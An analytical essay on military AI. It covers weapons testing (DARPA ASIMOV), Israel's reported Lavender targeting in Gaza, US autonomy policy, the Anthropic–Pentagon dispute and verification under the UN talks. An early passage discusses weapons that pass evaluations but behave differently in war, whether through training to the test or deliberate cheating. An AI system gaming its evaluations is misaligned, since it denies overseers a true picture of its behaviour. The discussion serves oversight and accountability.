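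Even a perfect inspection applies only to the version inspected, and an army could load a more lenient damage table afterwards. Evaluators could record a digital fingerprint of the software and settings and check each weapon against it later. But the army would hold the weapons, so someone outside it would need permission to check them.

A weapon may also do better in tests than in use without anyone intending to deceive. Saab expects its method of gradually increasing the strain to help autonomous systems learn ethically aligned actions. If developers train a weapon on the same kind of scenario that evaluators use to score it, a high score may mainly reflect that training. Evaluators would need to withhold some scenarios from training or test the weapon outdoors.

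The Pentagon wants to know if a contractor is cheating it, and an independent government team with access to the code has a fair chance of finding out. But if the armed forces themselves want a weapon that passes tests and behaves differently in war, the evaluators work for the department that is cheating. People outside the military cannot check for themselves, because they have no way to get an armed drone and test it as Volkswagen's critics could rent a car and drive it.

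### What DARPA has published

Outsiders could do part of this checking if they had the tests. In December 2024, DARPA promised that the work would be public and said it intended to make the eventual tools open to the world. But in its call for proposals, DARPA said it expected that contractors would need its permission before publishing any results. This would let DARPA release encouraging results and withhold the others. Open tools would also give makers more opportunity to train their systems specifically to pass the tests.

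Few results were public by late 2026. In January 2026 the programme's web page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, described the aims but gave no findings. In a paper published that May, Diller and colleagues credit DARPA with the funding but do not name ASIMOV, though their team, five principles and readiness levels all match Kitware's part of the programme. They do not report coverage or repeatability, so the paper does not show whether the test met the first-phase targets. They also list limits that matter for a weapon. Simulation cannot show whether a physical kill switch is reliable or how well the hardware resists tampering, and building the tests takes a great deal of expert labour.

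There seems to be no public confirmation that DARPA went ahead with the second phase. If the contracts began around the time of the announcement, the first phase would have ended around the end of 2025. The second phase was to add deliberate enemy deception and ethically difficult commands, and the government team could have collected field data to check the simulations against real sensors. If DARPA dropped that phase, ASIMOV never reached the stage most like the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

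## Lavender in Gaza: limits set by the people in command

According to Israeli intelligence officers who worked with Lavender during the war in Gaza, it is a decision-support system that rated people by how likely they were to be militants, so that officers could choose whom to bomb. Lavender is not a robot with an ethical governor, but the officers described two values that Arkin's governor also needs: a certainty threshold and a permitted number of civilian deaths. Commanders reportedly changed the permitted number of civilian deaths within hours of the attack that started the war.

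### From a rating to an air strike

The journalist Yuval Abraham, in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call published in April 2024, relied mainly on six intelligence officers. They described a process with roughly these steps:

1. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
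2. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.
3. An officer checked that the target was a man.
4. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when the man entered his family home.
5. Another program estimated how many civilians were in the house, and officers compared the estimate with the permitted number.
6. The air force bombed the house, sometimes hours after the alert.

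A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests characteristics that such a machine could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Many civilians also change phones and addresses during a war.

At its peak, Lavender flagged about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no such link.

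The true number may have been higher. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, which would normally produce more mistakes. A link to Hamas is also a looser standard than being a fighter. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers, which made it more likely to flag civilians. The designers' definition of "Hamas operative" therefore affected the ratings before any officer chose a threshold.

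B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, listening for a male voice, because the military wings have no women. This check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. B. said such handovers caused most of Lavender's mistakes. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the checks would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts could complete in about 23 eight-hour days. A more serious check was possible, although it would have slowed the bombing and taken analysts away from other work. If B. is right, human approval became a formality because somebody decided that speed mattered more, not because the software prevented longer checks. Sparrow expected armies to drop human approval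 as combat became faster, but in B.'s account the army kept the approval step and did little checking.

### The military's account and what outsiders can check

The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers could attack. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It said that analysts had to verify every target independently, and that officers assessed the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It also said that most munitions were precision-guided, and denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

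The IDF blamed Hamas for placing fighters and weapons among civilians. Abraham's sources partly agreed, but said the army also chose to bomb suspected militants in homes where there was no military activity, because they were easier to find there. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The main disputes are about what Lavender did and how carefully people checked the results.

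Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reported the results of a New York Times investigation that reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. It supports some parts of Abraham's account better than others:

| Claim | Abraham's sources | New York Times | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|---|
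| Lavender rated people and flagged about 37,000 | Four officers for the number flagged | Describes Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses | It is a database and makes no predictions |
| Officers relied on Lavender with little checking | Several officers, with B. giving the 20 seconds | Three officers said that in some units a listing was enough, while other units checked more | Superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on it alone |
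| Officers could risk 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior target | Two officers | An order permitted up to 20 | No automatic approval for 15 to 20 expected casualties |
| Commanders approved strikes expected to kill more than 100 civilians | Several officers | Four officers said this happened occasionally | No such strike on any Hamas target |

The last two denials come from a military spokesman whom The Washington Times (2024) quoted.

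The claim about the permitted number of deaths is the best supported. Evidence for the rating is weaker, since the New York Times describes Lavender much as the IDF does. But Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that detects "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, adding that people make the final decisions. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the denial that the army tries to predict who is a militant, but it took place before the war and does not show how officers used the system in Gaza.

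Abraham's sources are anonymous, and their accounts are not always consistent. One said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the army reportedly did not approve the automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the newspaper's report on Lavender does not independently confirm them.

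In the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony. The reported limit of 15 or 20 deaths did not meet that standard at first, but the later report of a military order makes it much more credible. Israeli law requires the magazine to submit such articles to a military censor and forbids it to reveal what the censor removed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems.

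### How the permitted number changed

Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on the morning of 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Kingsley reports that the military then changed its rules as follows:

| Period | Reported rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Many strikes only if officers expected no civilian harm, sometimes a risk of up to 5 deaths, rarely 10 or more |
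| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilian deaths per strike, even for the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | No daily limit |
| From November 2023 | Half the earlier number for low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |

Abraham's sources gave different accounts of the limit. B. said it was 15 in the first week, fell to 5, and then rose again, while another officer said it was 20 for most of his service. The two officers may have served in different units or at different times.

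A senior officer told the New York Times that the military changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. The military acknowledged the change and said its methods remained lawful. It had earlier told the Guardian that its policy on who counts as a lawful target had not changed. Both statements could be true, because an army can loosen its rules of engagement without changing its view of the law. The legal dispute is whether the looser rules still met the requirement of proportionality.

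Other armies also set such limits. A US general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike with 15 expected civilian deaths. A limit can therefore mean that a general has to make the difficult decision. Under the order of 7 October, by contrast, mid-ranking officers could themselves approve strikes with up to 20 expected civilian deaths.

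Two attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, show the effect. In 2014 air force officers telephoned his neighbours and the air force dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning, because the new order had made warning projectiles optional and officers rarely used them. The bomb killed al-Najjar and, according to his brother, 20 relatives, including a two-month-old baby.

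In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database. According to Middle East Eye, it listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when the Gaza health ministry's death toll was around 53,000. That is about five other people for each named fighter. The calculation covers the whole war, includes deaths in ground combat, and treats any fighter missing from the database as a civilian, so it does not measure Lavender's accuracy or the average toll of an air strike. The military told the Guardian the figures were incorrect.

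In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Israel rejected the conclusion, which concerns the conduct of the war as a whole and would not by itself establish how much Lavender contributed.

### The reported limits beside a damage table

Most of the values that people have to supply to Arkin's governor have a counterpart in these reports:

| Value in the governor | Reported counterpart in Gaza | Reported change |
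|---|---|---|
| Certainty threshold | Lavender rating needed to become a target | Lower on days with too few targets |
| Necessity score | Rank of the target | The lowest ranks became targets for strikes on homes |
| Damage table | Levels of 0, 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths | The highest level became standard on 7 October |
| Predicted damage | Estimate of people in the building | A statistical model often replaced close surveillance |

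Arkin's table allows "low" collateral damage for a target with a necessity of 2, but does not define "low". If an army counted 20 deaths as low and rated junior fighters at 2, the table would allow a strike expected to kill 20 bystanders in a family home. If the army rated them at 1, the table would forbid a strike expected to kill even one bystander.

A strict table would also need an accurate estimate of civilian harm. The Israeli military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and internet use in each with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents remained. Officers typically assumed that people had left a particular building at the same rate as they had left the surrounding area.

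Suppose 40 people lived in a building before the war and 30 remain. If a power cut disconnects half of their phones, the model detects only 37.5% of the original signals and estimates that 15 people are inside. A limit of 20 would then permit a strike that the true number should have blocked. These figures are invented, but power and network failures were common in Gaza, and the model also missed families who had gathered in one house. US officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model's accuracy, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. According to internal assessments, little or nothing changed for at least several weeks.

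The estimator in Arkin's design might have reduced the harm even with a limit of 20, because it looks for the least harmful way to drop the chosen bomb. But people still decide which bombs the aircraft carries. Three of Abraham's sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save expensive bombs. The IDF said it chooses munitions on operational and humanitarian grounds, and that unguided bombs can be precise when the aircraft calculates the release point.

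### Whether fixed limits would have restrained the commanders

B.'s account gives some evidence that fixed limits would have helped. He said that lowering the number to five "made it really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was at home. Officers at his level apparently obeyed the limit even when they disliked it. If nobody had been able to raise it, some families might have survived. Another source said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. A rule requiring a second person's approval would at least have prevented him from doing this alone.

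The high command itself raised the limit about seven hours after the attack began and dropped its daily limit after two days. If Israeli aircraft had carried Arkin's governor with the pre-war limits, the same commanders could have changed the damage table that afternoon, since the table has no two-key protection. If engineers had made the limits impossible to change, commanders who believed their country's survival was at stake could have ordered strikes from aircraft without the software. A governor would most likely have restrained junior officers until their superiors changed its settings.

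Outside pressure may have done more to restrain the army. Abraham's sources said the army stopped mass-producing junior targets partly because of American pressure. They also cited the need to save bombs and the fact that most homes had already been destroyed. The United States supplied many of the bombs, so it had influence over the commanders that no Israeli software could have had.

Several kinds of evidence would help to decide how much fixed limits could achieve:

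- A dated record of every change to the rating threshold and the permitted number of deaths, with the name of the person who made it and the reason.
- Records of strikes that officers proposed and the limit prevented.
- Data from the period when the limit was reportedly five. If strikes on occupied homes fell sharply, the limit worked. If officers lowered their estimates or gave targets a higher rank, they would probably have got around a fixed limit too.
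- Testimony about whether any lawyer or commander opposed the order of 7 October, and whether the high command could have ignored them.

The military holds most of this evidence, and some of it may not exist. Eleven officers told the New York Times that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead. Abraham's sources said the army had stopped even checking whether junior targets had died. Investigators with full access to the computers could therefore learn what officers expected a strike to do, but would need hospital records and witnesses in Gaza to find out its actual results.

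### Numbers that make harm look authorised

In the podcast, Abraham also claims that the language of targets and collateral damage allowed more Israelis to take part in the killing for longer, particularly those on the centre-left, who needed to believe that each strike had a military objective. He thinks it reassured foreign governments that supplied weapons, and he expects Israel to use it as a legal defence against the charge of genocide.

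The numbers could have this effect by changing the question an officer has to answer. Proportionality requires a judgement about each attack, but an officer given a limit of 20 may only ask whether the estimate of civilian deaths is below 20. One of Abraham's sources said that officers did not weigh attacks on junior targets individually, which the IDF denies. The law professor Michael Schmitt told the New York Times that mid-ranking officers might mistake the limit of 500 civilians a day for a quota they had to reach. Software can make the numbers seem more authoritative. The program that estimated civilian deaths sometimes gave fractions of a person, which looked precise even though nobody had checked who was in the house.

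B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." This is close to Arkin's argument that a machine without anger could behave better than a soldier. But the people who chose the threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths had also lived through 7 October, and several sources described a desire for revenge in the army.

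Numerical limits can also restrain people. B. said that officers hardly considered collateral damage in the first days, and that attacking became harder once the limit fell to five. Abraham reports that soldiers further to the right often said there were no innocent civilians in Gaza, which let them justify what they did without any calculation. A written limit also leaves evidence. The New York Times could report that commanders had accepted 20 deaths per strike because the order contained the number.

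An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers could give officers the same simulated strikes, telling some that the approved limit was 20 civilian deaths, some that it was 5, and others only to judge proportionality. If officers with a limit of 20 approved more deaths than those given no number, the limit would be acting as permission, and if they approved fewer, as a restraint. Repeating the test with limits attributed to either a commander or a computer would show whether the software added anything to the commander's authority.

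## US policy and the Anthropic dispute: who can change the rules

Israeli commanders reportedly changed their limits on civilian deaths within hours. In the United States, a public directive specifies who must approve an autonomous weapon and what they must check, which should make sudden changes harder. But the Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite or waive it. In 2026 the president ordered a revision. That year the Pentagon also excluded the AI company Anthropic from its supply chain after the company insisted on keeping two limits of its own.

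### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The department decides what is appropriate. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

Three senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before its formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Among other things, the officials have to verify that:

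- the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator
- the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon
- its use of AI will be consistent with the Pentagon's five AI principles

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from senior review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons, so a database like Lavender, which helped officers choose people to bomb, would probably escape senior review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

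The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. The waiver's effect so far is unclear. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, and Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived them. Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The committees might still not learn of a waiver until the weapon had been in use for a month.

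The directive is mainly meant to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A separate part requires commanders to follow the law of war. A commander who deliberately bombed a hospital would violate that requirement, but it gives nobody a way to stop them.

Officials must also check that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but it conflicts with the hard-coded ethics that Vanderelst and Winfield suggested, and a unit could use the same feature to loosen a limit. A modified weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. Lowering a certainty threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 might not count as a substantial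 difference.

### What has changed since 2025

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The strategy behind that phrase required officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days and to use models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military applications. Because every use of force is already supposed to be lawful, these requirements in practice remove suppliers' limits that go beyond the law. The Pentagon's own policies are then the only limits where the law sets none, which is largely the case for how much a person must do before a weapon fires.

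The president then ordered changes to those policies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the argument over what the new version should contain. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by late November. The latest public version is therefore from 2023, and outsiders cannot be sure that officials still follow it.

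The memorandum also replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its guidance, which included a list of prohibited uses of AI. The new memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". A steerable weapon is safer than one that ignores instructions, but it would pursue bad objectives as readily as good ones. But the memorandum also requires agencies to obey the law and protect civil liberties, and holds commanders accountable for this. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to those protections.

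The Pentagon does not seem to have withdrawn its five AI principles, but it has fewer people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ summarises the answers that officials on those projects gave:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Had the team identified risks in using the system in operations? | 6 of 10 had |
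| Did the requirements match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI? | 4 of 10 said they did not |
| Would anyone monitor the system continuously after deployment? | 3 of 10 did not know |

Some projects were at an early stage, and ten projects cannot represent 300. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The tenets come from a 2021 memo. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review.

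The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already reduced other checks in 2025. He cut the office that oversees realistic weapons testing to about half its size, although Directive 3000.09 relies on that office to set testing standards. He also removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and Air Force. A weapon can still pass every required review after cuts like these, but there are fewer reviewers, and they may be less willing to object after seeing their predecessors removed.

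A rule can also change without public notice. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new version of the US military's targeting doctrine that officials approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The latest public edition dates from 2018. The new version foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That reply describes current practice, so it can be true even though the doctrine foresees more autonomy in the future.

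These rules will probably soon apply to many more weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered officials to prepare for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and the Army wants autonomous artillery and other fire support in service by fiscal year 2028.

### Two limits in a contract

Anthropic, an American company, makes the Claude language models, which the US military had been using on classified networks. The company wanted its contract to prohibit the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

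In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not in good conscience drop the limits. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, though he did not object to such weapons in principle, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up, because agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant and AI can combine these into detailed profiles. He also acknowledged that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

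A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. If both sides meant what they said, they agreed on what the Pentagon should do with Claude and disagreed only about who could hold the department to that.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later described a wider disagreement. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks to CNBC on 20 November. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who supplies the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, "besides weapons developers". The restrictions he described are much broader than the two Amodei named, and outsiders cannot tell which account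 is accurate without seeing the terms the two sides discussed.

The government ended the contract, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contractors' work as well as its own. The label is normally for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The military still used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. This casts some doubt on how dangerous officials thought the software was, although replacing it during a war would also have carried risks. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has assessed the figure.

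### The two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled against the government. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat of that kind and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In her view, the government had wanted to make a public example of a company that criticised it. Her ruling left the military free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

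The other case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent because the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers interference by "any person", not only by an adversary. The majority also held that the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy, and that the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand had done no legally significant harm.

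The evidence of risk was modest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority of the judges found this fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

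Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds two details that weaken the government's case: Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

Both rulings can stand because they involve different laws. They are harder to reconcile on the government's motive, since Lin saw punishment for speech and the appeals court, on much the same record, saw a contract dispute.

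On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, Lin's injunction was last known to be blocking one designation while the other remained in force, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude.

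### Elected governments and private suppliers

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of a software company. If suppliers could decide which lawful operations to support, a few private people would hold part of a country's military power, with no guarantee that they would use good judgement. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service for an attack near Crimea. Some people admired the decision and others were appalled, but no electorate had authorised him to make it. Commanders also need to know before a battle whether their equipment will work.

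This argument is strongest when a legislature has made the rules in public. Congress has passed no general law on autonomous weapons, so in this dispute the "elected government" was mostly the defence secretary and his officials, acting under a directive they could amend. What counts as "any lawful use" also depends on who interprets the law. For most secret operations, the executive's own lawyers interpret it, and no judge reviews their conclusions.

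The argument for Anthropic can start from the more ordinary principle that nobody has to sell a product for a purpose they think is wrong. Several drug companies have refused to sell their products to states for lawful executions, without claiming a right to decide whether those states should have the death penalty. A supplier may also know things about its product that the buyer does not. Amodei's claim about reliability was largely technical, and the Pentagon could have answered it with test results.

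The principles conflict less than the dispute suggests. A government can choose a supplier with fewer scruples, and a company can refuse to be that supplier. Lin's ruling preserved both options. The principles conflict when the government also tries to stop other companies from using the supplier that refused, because refusing then costs that supplier far more than one contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the appeals court may have turned a power meant for hostile or compromised suppliers into one that covers domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

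One company's refusal would seldom stop the Pentagon. If any of five suppliers could fill an order, all five would have to refuse to block it, whereas one soldier's refusal may stop an unlawful attack that needs 20 soldiers. If each supplier had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance of all five refusing would be 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. The 50% figure is invented, and real companies watch one another, so their decisions may not be independent. But competition between suppliers clearly makes each one's refusal a weaker safeguard.

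### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept limits similar to Anthropic's. The published wording bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than it seems, because Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgement.

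The Pentagon might weaken the directive, but OpenAI said its contract referred to the rules as they stood at the time, so a later change would not loosen the limits on its models. This would solve the problem if it works. The company also said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with cleared employees involved. A drone could still use such a model, but only while its data link worked. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. It has published only extracts of the contract.

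Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. By then the Pentagon had little need to compromise with Anthropic.

### What a supplier can enforce after delivery

A supplier has a few ways to hold a military customer to its limits, and each can fail:

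| Means of control | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The supplier learning of a breach | The use is secret |
| Supplier's own cloud and filters | The customer continuing to use them | The customer moves to a model on its own computers |
| Refusals trained into the model | The model recognising the forbidden use | The customer retrains the model or describes the task differently |
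| Remote shut-off | A connection and the legal right to use it | The government forbids it |

NSPM-11 deals with the last of these directly. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is understandable, since a company could otherwise switch off an air-defence system during an attack. But the same requirement would prevent a manufacturer from controlling a weapon's ethical rules, as it could under Vanderelst and Winfield's scheme of checking them against a secure server.

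Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) takes this to mean companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, which goes slightly further than the text. A contract term gives a company a legal argument but no technical means of stopping a use it objects to, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, few suppliers would want to risk a legal dispute.

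The ruling also matters for the missile that Galliott and Scholz proposed, which would refuse to hit a marked hospital even if a person ordered the attack. If the Pentagon wanted that veto, there would be no conflict. A manufacturer that kept the veto against the Pentagon's wishes could become a supply-chain risk, because the court accepted that a supplier's training of a model can constrain operations and did not require a hostile motive.

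### Military models that refuse less

Armies have practical reasons to want fewer refusals. A model trained for the public may decline to answer a medic's question about blast injuries or an analyst's question about how a terrorist group makes its bombs. Anthropic advertised in 2025 that its government models refused less often when working with classified material.

EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds language models for soldiers, reported in 2026 on how models responded to military questions written by US Army veterans. The most restrictive public model it tested refused nearly all of the questions. The company then removed most of the refusals from one of its own models, which became slightly worse at other military tasks. EdgeRunner argued that developers of models built only for military use should aim for no refusals.

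The finding is a fair complaint about models for the general public, but it doesn't fully support the goal. A refusal rate counts every refusal equally, whether the model declines to explain how a mortar works, which is a nuisance, or declines to draft a false justification for shelling a clinic, which is what machine ethics is meant to achieve. If the buyer asks only for a lower rate, the developer may remove both refusals, because removing either improves the score. A better test would include some unlawful requests and count complying with any of them as a failure.

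### The UN talks and the problem of verification

If a treaty set the rules, no defence ministry could change them alone. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on the elements of a possible agreement, which would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and would require human judgement and control over the rest. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in Geneva on 16 to 20 November 2026. The UN secretary-general had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of that year.

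The convention's members decide by consensus, so one objector can block a treaty. The United States and Russia both voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2025. Even a successful conference could at most have started negotiations. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for landmines, but probably without the countries building the most capable weapons.

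Any treaty would also have to deal with software that inspectors cannot see. Inspectors can count missiles and measure launch tubes, but a drone that needs a person's approval before it fires may be physically identical to one that does not, and an army could remove that requirement with an update. Comparing digital fingerprints of the software, as evaluators could for a tested weapon, would help. But states would have to open their most secret systems to foreigners, and an army could install the approved version before an inspection and replace it afterwards.

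Treaties without inspection can have some effect, because they give officers a reason to refuse and journalists a standard to apply. But they do not stop a government that is determined to cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years.

Individual attacks may be easier to verify than weapons. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that states keep detailed records of each attack, including the human decision to carry it out, and seal them with a digital fingerprint so that nobody could rewrite them later. After a suspicious attack, investigators could ask for the record and check that it was the original. The army could keep its secrets until then, and a refusal would itself be informative. But the records could show only that somebody had approved each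 attack, not whether they had considered it carefully. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets would still have left a complete set of approvals.
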